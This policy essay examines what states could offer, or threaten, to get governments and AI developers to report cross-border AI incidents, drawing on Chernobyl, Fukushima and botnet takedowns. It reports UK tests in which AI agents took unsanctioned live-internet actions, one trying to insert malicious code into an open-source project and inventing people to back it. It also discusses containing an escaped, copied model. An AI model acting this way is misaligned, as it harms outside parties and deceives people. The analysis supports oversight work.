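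Australia could formally link data centre access to incident reporting. If a foreign investment raises national security risks, the Treasurer can impose conditions or order a sale, according to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment In Australian Data Centres*. One condition could require a tenant to alert Australia's cyber agency within 24 hours of learning that its AI had broken into a network in Australia. The government's leverage would need to last beyond construction, when it can no longer refuse planning permission. The licensing system for large data centres proposed in the parliamentary committee's Recommendation 25 might provide that leverage, although Piper Alderman describes the system's purpose as setting standards for power, water and location.

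Conditions have to fit the project. Xinhua reported that the committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models that companies train in Australia. That rule would not cover the Western Downs campus, where Anthropic plans to run finished models rather than train new ones.

A refusal is fairly believable, since Queensland has already delayed a A$32 billion project and many local people would welcome a rejection. The power to refuse also applies to Chinese companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly waited more than a year for foreign investment clearance for a much smaller Australian data centre. But economists expect data centres to bring Australia as much as A$150 billion of investment by 2030, and the federal government, which wants the warnings, would be asking Queensland to give up the jobs. Companies can also build elsewhere, though New York's suspension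 of environmental permits for large new data centres in July suggests that their choices are narrowing.

### Access to markets

The European Union has the largest market outside the United States and China. Its AI Act places the strictest duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this threshold with those in proposed treaties. If these makers fail to report serious incidents, the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that they restrict or withdraw the model.

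The largest fine would be about $390 million on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, or roughly a week of the company's research spending that year. A company might accept such a fine to avoid a damaging disclosure. Exclusion from the market would hurt it much more, but would also hurt the European businesses and hospitals that use its model, so the EU would probably impose the fine but hesitate to exclude the company.

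Market rules matter directly to officials in Washington, unlike a lease in Queensland. TimesLIVE reported that Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news have angered the Trump administration, and that Washington has called planned user-safety duties "censorship". Other governments could therefore offer to simplify their rules. The EU, for example, could accept a report made under a future American federal law as fulfilling its own reporting duty, if Washington passed warnings to the affected member states. This would save American companies paperwork, and Europe would give up little.

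Larger concessions would be a bad trade. A government that dropped a safety rule in return for warnings might make incidents more common, and it would struggle to defend the deal at home. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thinks Australian leaders have decided that public concern about AI favours action even if the United States objects.

### Confidentiality and legal restraint

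An affected state controls how it will treat a government that admits to an incident. Portugal, for example, could promise to keep the technical details of a prompt U.S. notification secret and not to use them as evidence in a claim against the United States. The United States cannot make this promise to itself, however rich it is, because only a possible accuser can make it, and even a poor country can do so.

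Australia's proposed protection for companies that report incidents could serve as a template. Portugal would give up little by promising similar protection to another government, because without that government's warning it might have no evidence.

The threat to withhold this protection is also credible, because a state that discovered a concealed incident would want to press its claim and would lose nothing by refusing to be lenient. In the illustrative model, if legal claims and exposed secrets make up 30 of the 100 units of R, a promise that covers only governments that report would cut the necessary payment from 45 to 15, since a government caught hiding the incident would still face the full loss.

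The promise would be hard to keep. Victims can bring their own lawsuits, and a new government might not feel bound by an assurance its predecessor gave by telephone. An agreement limiting what courts could accept as evidence, signed before any incident, would be more reliable, but it would cover only the countries that signed it.

### Knowledge that the leaders lack

Foreign police can seize a server, and affected states also have information that the home state cannot see. Once the copied agent in the invented case runs in Brazil, the Californian company no longer receives its logs. The hospital group in Portugal can find out which records the agent opened, and the Brazilian hosting firm knows who paid for the server and how. The company needs this evidence to learn how its model behaves without supervision.

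Portugal would be foolish to withhold urgent information while the agent might still be in its hospitals. Afterwards, it could offer a full technical account if the United States gave an equally full one.

#### The British tests of July 2026

A foreign institute can also find faults in the leaders' models through testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did so in July 2026, partly by accident. It was comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents try to solve a security challenge, and it ran 122 attempts across seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block misuse.

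On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

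Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it does not know how far they believed they were in a fictional test. But the faulty prompts do not explain all of the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

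The result shows that a leading American model could behave this way under permissive conditions. A foreign institute's test that found no problems would prove much less. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can alter test results considerably, and they quote AISI's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

In this case a British agency, AISI, knew of the incident before the American developers did. It told GitHub, the American platform where the agents had acted, and other affected parties, and it is investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. It published its account in August without asking for anything in return. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October after tightening its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

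The UK could hardly have withheld the findings until Washington promised warnings in return. AISI can test models without their filters only because the companies trust it, and they could end that arrangement. Withholding them would also have left the targets of the attacks in danger. A more credible policy would be to share urgent findings with everyone but reserve testing methods and full data for governments that share theirs. An institute could test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's permission, so it might learn things that Beijing wanted to know.

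### Leverage over companies and over governments

| What other states hold | Main holders | Who loses first if they refuse it | Would they refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip machinery and manufacture | Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Companies that design or use AI chips | Not to the United States; largely refused to China already |
| Land, power and approvals | Countries with room for data centres, such as Australia | The AI company | Yes, if voters agree |
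| Market access | The EU and other large markets | The AI company and its local customers | Fines are likely, a ban is doubtful |
| Confidentiality and legal restraint | Any affected state | The home state's government | Yes, at no cost |
| Logs and test results | Affected states and testing institutes | The AI company | Only once the emergency is over |

Most of these offers mainly affect companies rather than governments, because frontier AI is mostly a private business. Companies rent the data centres, sell the subscriptions and have to repair the models. If an official in Washington decides not to warn Australia about an incident, the company could lose a data centre lease in Queensland, while the government would lose some tax revenue and hear complaints from the industry. Some officials might even prefer the data centre to be built in the United States.

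For many incidents, leverage over the company is enough, because the company knows first and can send the warning itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had projects pending in Australia, which may have encouraged them to welcome a reporting law, though both were also facing public anger. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said at the October hearing that a long investigation had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its agents. The Australian government cannot independently check that claim.

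Pressure on a company does not help when its government decides whether to report an incident. American intelligence might discover the theft of a model and classify it, or a system that fails might belong to the armed forces. A Chinese company may not be free to answer a foreign regulator, since China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official approval. In these cases other states need to offer something the government itself values, such as legal restraint or simpler market rules.

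Pressure on American companies can also lead the US government to side with them against a reporting duty. It already treats some foreign technology rules as trade grievances, and it could treat a reporting duty backed by the threat of exclusion the same way. Australia can reduce this risk by applying the same duty to every frontier developer, including Chinese ones.

### Certification of whole countries

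One proposal would aim the pressure at governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Allison Carnegie, whose work on secrecy bears on the costs of reporting, was part of the team. The system would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
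2. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that involve AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. In the stronger version, a country must impose these trade rules to keep its own certificate.

The last step is meant to keep countries from leaving the burden of punishing an offender to others. A country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own access to the certified markets.

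Countries already make access conditional on meeting standards in transport. Ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break international maritime standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

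The proposal concerns AI regulation in general, so a duty to warn other countries would have to be added. Inspectors could check whether a country has a domestic reporting law but not whether it is concealing incidents, although a country caught hiding one could lose its certificate. The scheme would not cover military AI.

The main objection is that countries which depend on American AI would not carry out the threat to ban it. If the United States lost its certificate, Portugal would have to refuse software that its hospitals and banks use every day, and would suffer far more than the United States. In most of the transport precedents, the country imposing the ban suffers less than its target. When American regulators bar a small country's airlines, American travellers barely notice. Many of the states that would have to impose the AI ban also rely on the United States for their defence.

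Making enforcement a condition of membership helps only if the certificate remains valuable. A country that ignored the ban would lose access to the certified markets, but if Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all ignored it, they would have little market access left to lose. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a version of this weakness, warning that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that would reduce the agreement to its weaker form, if it survived at all. They also observe that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

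Such a ban would be easier to impose on China than on the United States. Australia barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and many American allies could tolerate excluding Chinese AI services. But a trade ban would not stop people from downloading Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing might reasonably see a rule that the United States could safely break as a tool of American policy.

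Smaller penalties would be more credible against both countries. Certified states could refuse to buy AI agents for public hospitals from developers in a country that had concealed an incident, without restricting other uses. Portugal could find another supplier for its hospitals, so it might impose this penalty, but the loss would again fall on the company first.

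## Foreign help after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Most of the offers discussed so far would affect a company before its government. Help with containment can matter directly to a government, which has to deal with any accident on its territory. The closest precedents are the two worst accidents at nuclear power stations, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Both countries had large nuclear industries and, unlike many of the countries that reported meningitis cases to get vaccine, could pay for what they needed. If the prospect of foreign help makes advanced states report accidents sooner, it should have done so in these cases. Officials would have needed to have the help in mind before they reported the accidents, so the order of events matters.

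### Chernobyl

#### From the explosion to the first statement

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The first reports to Moscow were badly wrong. The energy ministry told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that firefighters had put out the fire by 3.30 a.m. and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified papers. The leaders soon received worse news, and the evacuation began on 27 April.

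The Soviet government had still told no foreign government when the Politburo met on Monday 28 April. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) translates the working record of the meeting. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, said the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Only Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, gave a reason, saying the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

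Andrei Gromyko, a former foreign minister, suggested giving friendly countries special information because they bought Soviet equipment for their own nuclear plants. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. Nobody argued that a statement would bring foreign help. The record may omit some of the members' remarks, but it covers the exchange about the statement in some detail.

That morning, workers arriving at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station, about 100 km north of Stockholm, set off radiation alarms. Swedish researchers worked out that the material came from a power station rather than a weapon and traced it to the area around Chernobyl, according to the Kyiv Post. A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies, but the authorities denied knowing of any problem, according to *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, a press report of the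 time. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet state television read out a statement about the accident that was 44 words long by Bowdoin College's count.

The denials may have been partly honest. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that only a small circle knew of the accident, so the officials who answered the telephone may not have known. OpenAI's chief executive likewise did not know of the Medicare breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister.

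It is unclear how much the Swedish calls hastened the statement, since the Politburo's record does not mention them and Gorbachev may already have made up his mind. Either way, Dobrynin's remark points to fear of exposure as a motive, though he seems to have overestimated American intelligence. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020), a second volume of the collection, the CIA learned of the accident from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. In the earlier model, officials act on the chance of exposure they perceive, which can be higher than the true chance.

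#### Requests, offers and refusals

The Soviet Union asked for help about 13 hours after the broadcast. At 8.10 a.m. on Tuesday 29 April, a scientific officer from its embassy in Bonn arrived without an appointment at the Atomforum, the West German nuclear industry association. According to Time, he asked whether the Germans knew anyone who could advise on putting out a graphite fire. Soviet diplomats made a similar request in Stockholm.

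Outsiders learned more from these requests than from the official statement. From the officer's description, the Atomforum's experts concluded that the reactor core had melted and that the fire was out of control, according to a report reprinted under the wrong year in the Otago Daily Times' *1985*. Because they needed advice, the Soviet authorities gave these specialists details of the accident, but on the same day they refused to give the Swedish ambassador any more information.

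The United States formally offered technical and humanitarian help that Tuesday, when Rozanne Ridgway, an assistant secretary of state, met the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Humanitarian, Technical Aid to Soviets*. American press guidance held by the Reagan Library records that a Soviet diplomat delivered the reply on Wednesday, which thanked President Ronald Reagan but said that the Soviet Union did not need assistance for the moment. A Soviet text in the same library states that the country had the materials and the scientific and technical means to do the work itself.

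Soviet leaders knew that this was at best half true. *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986), written by a Politburo member, describes the situation as catastrophic and mentions shortages of equipment and materials for decontamination. The notes date from the day before the refusal, so a lack of need does not explain it. The leaders may have disliked accepting help from their main rival, or feared what American engineers would see at the site, but neither the note nor the Politburo papers give such a reason.

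Moscow did accept help from an American doctor, Robert Gale, a bone-marrow specialist from the University of California, Los Angeles, who arrived on 2 May to treat people with severe radiation sickness. Armand Hammer, an American oil executive with long-standing Soviet connections, backed the mission, and the US government learned about its progress from his staff. By 8 May Gale's team had chosen 33 patients for transplants and was doing two operations a day, according to State Department papers in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Soviets indicated that they did not need more foreign specialists. Thirteen patients eventually received bone-marrow transplants, and only two of them were alive three years later.

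The same papers report that West Germany was lending two special robots to survey the damage, and that Moscow was looking for more ideas from abroad. On 8 May an American diplomat repeated the offer of help and asked for information. His Soviet counterpart was polite but promised only to pass on the request for information.

#### The visit of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had no power to demand information. Its director general, Hans Blix, noted that there were guidelines but no binding multilateral rules on releasing such information. He said that the Soviet ambassador first told him of the accident on the evening of 28 April. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that an IAEA spokesman gave the date as 29 April. By either account, Sweden had already raised the alarm.

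Blix visited the Soviet Union from 5 to 9 May and flew past the damaged reactor by helicopter. Soviet officials promised him daily radiation readings from a station about 60 km from the plant and from six others along the western border. The first readings reached Vienna on 9 May, 13 days after the explosion. Neighbouring countries had needed such readings most in the first few days, when they were deciding whether to keep cows indoors or ban fresh milk.

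In late August, Soviet scientists gave an IAEA meeting in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank account of the accident that put most of the blame on the plant's operators. But Savranskaya documents that Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, had told the Politburo on 3 July that reactors of this type were potentially dangerous by design. International cooperation produced far more detail than the television statement, but only after four months, and the state still chose what to emphasise.

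### The two conventions of 1986

The accident quickly led to two treaties. The leaders of seven industrialised countries, meeting in Tokyo in early May, offered aid and called for better rules on sharing information. On 14 May Gorbachev made his own proposals, which closely resembled those from Tokyo, according to a draft American response in the Reagan Library (1986). The IAEA's members adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

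#### Early notification

The notification treaty applies to accidents at any nuclear reactor, and at other facilities such as fuel plants and waste stores, that have released radioactive material across a border, or may do so, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A state that has such an accident must do the following:

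- notify the countries that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith", with the nature, time and place of the accident
- promptly send whatever data it has on the cause, the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures
- update this information as the emergency develops
- answer requests for more information from affected countries as far as reasonably practicable

Every member must also name a contact point that is available at all hours. Australia had no such contact point in September 2026, when OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours.

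The treaty requires notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours, and the government with the accident makes the first judgement about whether another country is at risk. Reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary. The treaty does not let the IAEA inspect a plant to check whether a government is hiding something, and it sets no penalty for failing to report. A member can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other side has opted out of that procedure.

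The treaty offers nothing in return for a warning. Its only provision on practical help covers a country without nuclear activities whose neighbour has a nuclear programme but has not joined the treaty. If that country asks, the IAEA must study whether a radiation monitoring system could be set up there, to detect accidents the neighbour might not report.

#### Assistance

Under the second treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law), any member may, but need not, ask other members or the IAEA for help, whether or not the accident began on its territory. Members that receive a request must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they may decline.

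Many of the rules protect the state that asks for help. It keeps overall control of the work inside its borders, both sides must protect confidential information, and either side can ask to end the help at any time. The state must also give foreign personnel legal immunity, deal with claims against them and generally not sue them for accidental damage, although members can opt out of some of these duties. Helpers may offer help for free, and they must consider the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to charge.

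Neither treaty makes help depend on prompt notification. A government that hides an accident can still ask for experts later, so the help gives it little reason to report sooner. Likewise, in April 1986 the United States offered help the day after Moscow admitted an accident it had hidden for most of three days.

The notification treaty took effect on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and the assistance treaty followed on 26 February 1987. Since then, countries appear to have asked for assistance a few dozen times, mostly after accidents with medical or industrial radiation sources. Brazil asked for help in 1987, when scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died. Georgia asked after woodcutters found highly radioactive objects in a forest in 2001. Ukraine used the treaty to request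 equipment after Russia's invasion in 2022. Countries with large nuclear industries have rarely needed help with their own reactors, and when they do, they tend to arrange it directly with other countries.

### Fukushima

#### Notification without a bargain

At 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck north-east Japan, and within an hour a tsunami had cut off most of the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), notified the government at 3.42 p.m., as Japanese law required. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared a nuclear emergency at 7.03 p.m., and Japan informed the IAEA that day.

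| Event | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the accident | 1.23 a.m., 26 April 1986 | About 3.40 p.m., 11 March 2011 |
| The government learns of it | Within hours, from misleading reports | Within minutes |
| First national announcement | Almost 68 hours later | About three and a half hours later |
| The IAEA learns from the government | 28 or 29 April | 11 March |
| The United States offers help | 29 April | 11 March |
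| The government asks for foreign help | 29 April, for advice on the fire | 14 March, formally, from the United States |

Japan reported Fukushima much faster than the Soviet Union reported Chernobyl, but the prospect of help is unlikely to be the reason. Japanese law set out when TEPCO and the government had to report, the whole world knew about the earthquake, and nobody could have concealed the evacuation of towns around the plant. Japan had also joined the notification treaty. Any of these, or Japan's free press, could explain the speed.

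A short first notice of the emergency at Fukushima came quickly, but it did not reach everyone, and facts that reflected badly on the plant's operator, TEPCO, came out slowly. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that only about 20 per cent of residents of the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered people within 3 km to leave, at 9.23 p.m. on the first evening. TEPCO did not publicly accept until May 2011 that reactor cores had melted. In 2016 it admitted that, under its own manual, it could have said so within about three days.

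#### Friction with an ally

The United States was Japan's closest ally and had tens of thousands of troops there, yet early cooperation on Fukushima was poor. On the first day, Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, announced that the US Air Force had flown coolant to a Japanese nuclear plant. American officials then had to explain that it had not. A week later the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that Japan had turned down an early American offer to help cool the reactors because the offer was based on the assumption that Japan would scrap them. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, said he knew of no such refusal.

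The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent two specialists in this type of reactor on 12 March and prepared a larger team after Japan formally requested help on 14 March. John Roos, the American ambassador, asked for American experts to work in the prime minister's office, where officials were making the main decisions. Edano refused, according to a private Japanese inquiry published in 2012. Japan was willing to consult the experts but did not want foreign officials in the office.

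The Americans then struggled to get reliable data. On 16 March Gregory Jaczko, the regulator's chairman, wrongly told Congress that the pool holding used fuel at reactor 4 had lost its water. The United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 km from the plant, although Japan had evacuated only those within 20 km. More complete information from Japan could have prevented the mistake, and the wider American zone embarrassed the Japanese government. Poor information can therefore make foreign restrictions harsher, which gives a government some reason to share data once others know about an accident.

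Regular meetings between the two governments and TEPCO began around 22 March and improved matters, but the most dangerous days had already passed.

#### Data in both directions

Japan's sharing of its radiation forecasts is the best evidence from either accident that a government shared information to get help. The science ministry sent the forecasts to the US military through the foreign ministry on 14 March, but the Japanese public did not see them until 23 March. An official told the parliamentary commission in 2012 that the ministry had shared them with the US military because Japan was seeking American support.

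This disclosure went to a helper, three days after the world learned of the accident. The forecasts were rough because they lacked reliable figures for how much radiation was escaping. Even so, they might have helped families who fled north-west, into the path of the heaviest contamination.

From 17 to 19 March 2011, American aircraft measured radiation on the ground around Fukushima, and the results clearly showed a contaminated strip to the north-west. The United States gave the maps to Japan's foreign ministry, which forwarded them to the nuclear regulator and the science ministry. Neither used them promptly to guide evacuations. Foreign help can go unused if nobody is responsible for passing it to the people making decisions.

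#### Robots, pumps and water treatment

Japan accepted equipment more readily. A German-made concrete pump with a boom more than 50 metres long began spraying water into the fuel pool at reactor 4 on 22 March. The US Navy supplied barges of fresh water because the seawater TEPCO had been using could corrode the reactors and leave salt in them. In April, PackBots, small remote-controlled robots from the American company iRobot, measured conditions inside reactor buildings that were too radioactive for people to enter. Japan was a world leader in industrial robots but had none ready for this task.

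The largest foreign contribution at Fukushima was in cleaning the contaminated water. Cooling the melted fuel had produced more than 100,000 tonnes of highly contaminated water by June, and the plant was running out of storage. TEPCO bought a treatment system that combined equipment from the French company Areva and the American company Kurion with Japanese machines. It started on 17 June and stopped after about five hours, when a filter had already absorbed the amount of radioactive material expected over weeks of use. After repairs and adjustments, the plant could reuse treated water for cooling from late June.

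Japan's neighbours learned less from this cooperation than the countries that supplied help did. On 4 April, TEPCO began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea and China complained that they had received little or no warning. Japan was sharing data with American experts at the time, but South Korea had no equipment at the plant and no team in the daily meetings.

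### Which help advanced states accept

| Form of help | Response | What it asked of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a graphite fire | The Soviet Union requested it | Describing the fire to foreign specialists |
| A private medical team | The Soviet Union accepted it, then wanted no more specialists | Access to patients in Moscow |
| Robots, pumps and water barges | Both countries accepted equipment | Little beyond the conditions it had to work in |
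| Water treatment | Japan bought it | Details of the contaminated water |
| Radiation surveys by American aircraft | Japan accepted the results but hardly used them at first | Tolerating independent measurements |
| A general offer from the US government | The Soviet Union declined it | Possibly opening the site to a rival |
| Foreign experts in the prime minister's office | Japan refused | Sharing in political decisions |

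The Soviet and Japanese governments mostly accepted help that solved a defined problem and stayed under their control. They could use equipment such as robots without consulting its maker or a foreign government on matters such as evacuation. They were less willing to accept help that would have let another state see how they made decisions or comment on those decisions. The Soviet Union's choice of an American doctor over American officials fits this pattern, though one invitation cannot establish it.

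Japan, a US ally, eventually gave American officials much more access than the Soviet Union would have, but it too guarded its authority during the first week of the Fukushima accident. A leading AI state would probably be at least as protective after an AI incident, because the details could expose its intelligence methods and a company's most valuable product.

### Did the prospect of help bring the warning forward?

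Neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima shows any sign that the prospect of foreign help led to an earlier first warning. In both accidents, the first announcement came before the requests for help and the offers of it, but this is weak evidence because a government may speak in the hope of offers that nobody has yet made. The Politburo's record is better evidence. Soviet leaders discussed when to speak, and the reason they gave was that outsiders would find out. The record of Japan's early hours suggests that legal duties prompted the first warning there.

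Two cases cannot show that offers of help never induce a government to report an accident. Both accidents released radiation that instruments could detect abroad, so exposure was likely and help could make little difference. A better test would be an accident that a government could hide. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, and contaminated a large area within the Soviet Union. Moscow did not publicly acknowledge it until 1989. Foreign countries could not offer help after an accident they did not know about, and the Soviet Union would have found it hard to believe a promise of secret help for its nuclear weapons workers. Kyshtym suggests that governments conceal accidents when exposure is unlikely, but it does not test a credible, confidential offer made in advance.

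The accidents do suggest that help affects what states share after the first announcement. The Soviet officer in Bonn had to describe the fire to get advice, and Japan sent its forecasts to the Americans because it wanted their support. An offer of containment help might therefore yield technical details about an AI incident sooner. But the information in these cases went to specialists and an ally, not to everyone at risk. Affected states would benefit only if the helper could pass on the parts they needed, such as network addresses to block. The assistance treaty lets helpers use confidential information only for the help itself, so an AI agreement with the same rule would need an explicit exception for urgent warnings.

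Offers of help may persuade governments to report AI incidents more readily than nuclear accidents, because help with AI may be more urgent. The robots at Fukushima were useful five weeks after the tsunami, and the water treatment after three months. Seizing a server that holds a stolen model might work only in the first few hours. A government that hid the theft of a model could therefore lose its best chance of containing it, while one that hid a reactor accident could expect the same help later. This urgency would make help more persuasive only if officials believed that outsiders could do something useful.

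### Who could help contain a frontier model?

Nuclear engineers outside the Soviet Union and Japan knew how reactors behaved, although few had dealt with burning graphite or melted fuel. Experience with frontier models is much more concentrated. The developer has the model's files, its training history and logs of what it has done, and no outsider starts with all three. But containment involves several jobs, and other organisations are better at some of them than the developer.

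| Task | Who could help | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model on the machines where it normally runs | The cloud company, if the developer rents its machines | A request from the developer or a legal order |
| Find copies elsewhere | Cloud and hosting companies, cyber agencies | Network addresses and ways to recognise the model's files or activity |
| Predict what it will try next | Rival developers, AI security institutes | Logs, test results and possibly access to the model |
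| Remove it from victims' networks | Cyber agencies, security companies, the victims' own staff | A description of its methods |

Stopping a model is usually easiest when it runs on its developer's machines. Britain's AISI could end its July 2026 tests quickly because it controlled the experiment, but this does not show that it could stop a copy on somebody else's computers. Once thieves have copied a model's files, nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

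A copy still needs somewhere to run, and the largest models require many advanced chips working together, which narrows the search to data centres and well-equipped companies. A hosting firm in Brazil could look for a new customer who suddenly rented such machines. Smaller or compressed versions would be harder to find because they need less hardware. The agent in the invented case might also keep using the original model through a stolen password, and the developer could then cut off its access in California.

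Rival developers probably know most about how such a model might behave. They train comparable systems, monitor their own agents for misconduct and have staff who can read the logs. Anthropic's engineers might quickly recognise a trick that an escaped OpenAI agent was using, especially if their own models had tried it. But OpenAI would hesitate to show a competitor what an unreleased model can do. A government institute would be more neutral, though it has fewer people and computers than a large developer. AISI has the unusual advantage of having tested leading American models with their filters off.

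Offering this knowledge would do little to induce the United States to report incidents. Most of the rival developers, cloud companies and security specialists are American, so Washington could assemble a strong team without telling another government. It might still lack something it needs. Japan had reactor manufacturers and excellent robot makers, yet it had to import robots and water filters after the Fukushima accident. Such gaps may become visible only during an emergency. The United States would most predictably lack legal authority over machines abroad and the evidence that foreign victims hold.

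China has capable developers and cyber specialists, but American companies have more experience with the strongest models. Beijing would have good reasons to refuse them access to a Chinese laboratory, much as Moscow declined American help after Chernobyl. It might accept a private specialist, a software tool or advice from a country it considered less threatening. Accepting such help would reveal fewer secrets, but the helper could still learn from the Chinese engineers' questions what kind of incident was under way.

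An AI agreement could copy features of the assistance treaty, whose members must tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available and on what financial terms. A similar register for AI could list people who can analyse an agent's logs or trace rented chips, with phone numbers where they can be reached at night. Governments could also agree in advance who would be liable if a foreign expert wiped the wrong server, so that legal negotiations don't delay the response.

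An AI agreement could also reward fast reporting, which the nuclear treaties do not. Helpers might work for free if a government warned affected states within 24 hours, and bill it if it waited. They would help in both cases, so victims would not suffer because a neighbouring government delayed. However, the bill would matter little to the United States or China, and a larger penalty would make a government that had already missed the deadline less willing to ask for help.

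## Cross-border takedowns of botnets

The Soviet Union and Japan could choose among offers of foreign help because their damaged reactors were on their own territory. A government that wants to shut down a botnet rarely has that choice. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one person or group controls over the internet, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to steal bank passwords, send spam and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

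Most large botnets have parts in many countries. The controllers send orders from rented or hacked servers, and the infected machines find those servers through domain names, which companies around the world register. Victims can live anywhere, while suspects often stay where their own government won't arrest them. American police can't seize a server in Kazakhstan, and an American judge can't give orders to a Russian company that registers domain names. If one country acts alone, the criminals can use the servers and domain names they still hold elsewhere to regain control.

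Occasionally one country can take down a botnet alone. In May 2026 Dutch police and the Dutch national cyber centre took a botnet of 17 million devices offline, according to TechNadu's *Massive 17-Million Device Botnet in the Netherlands Dismantled* (2026). They could do this because all 200 of its controlling servers were in the Netherlands.

### How a takedown works

Police in several countries usually go through the same steps:

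1. Investigators and security companies study the malware and trace its servers. They often start from a single victim or a single suspicious machine.
2. The police forces concerned agree on a date and divide the work. In Europe, the EU's police agency, Europol, and Eurojust, which helps prosecutors work together, often coordinate this.
3. Each country obtains warrants or court orders under its own law.
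4. Police take over the servers at about the same time, and arrest any suspects they can reach.
5. The infected machines keep asking for orders, so the authorities redirect those requests to safe servers that they control.
6. The safe servers record the network addresses of the infected machines. Police pass these to computer emergency response teams (CERTs), national bodies that help victims of cyberattacks.
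7. Owners and internet providers remove the malware.

Security companies had tried parts of this method without the police. In early 2009, Microsoft, other companies, researchers and domain-name organisations formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the Conficker computer worm. They blocked the domain names through which its creators could have sent commands to infected machines. This kept the creators from using the network, but the group had no power to make arrests, and millions of computers stayed infected.

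### Gameover Zeus, 2014

Gameover Zeus stole banking passwords, which its operators used to transfer the victims' money. It infected between 500,000 and one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The FBI put the losses at more than $100 million.

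The American operation began when British police told the FBI about a suspicious server in the UK, according to Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*. The server held a list of hundreds of transfers, and FBI agents matched entries to thefts from American companies. Police from more than ten countries took part in the takedown in late May and early June 2014, and the authorities seized servers in Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and elsewhere.

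Some of the domain names that infected machines could contact for instructions were Russian. A court in Pittsburgh had no power over the Russian companies that managed them, so it ordered American internet providers to block connections to those names. This protected machines in the United States, but other countries would have needed orders of their own.

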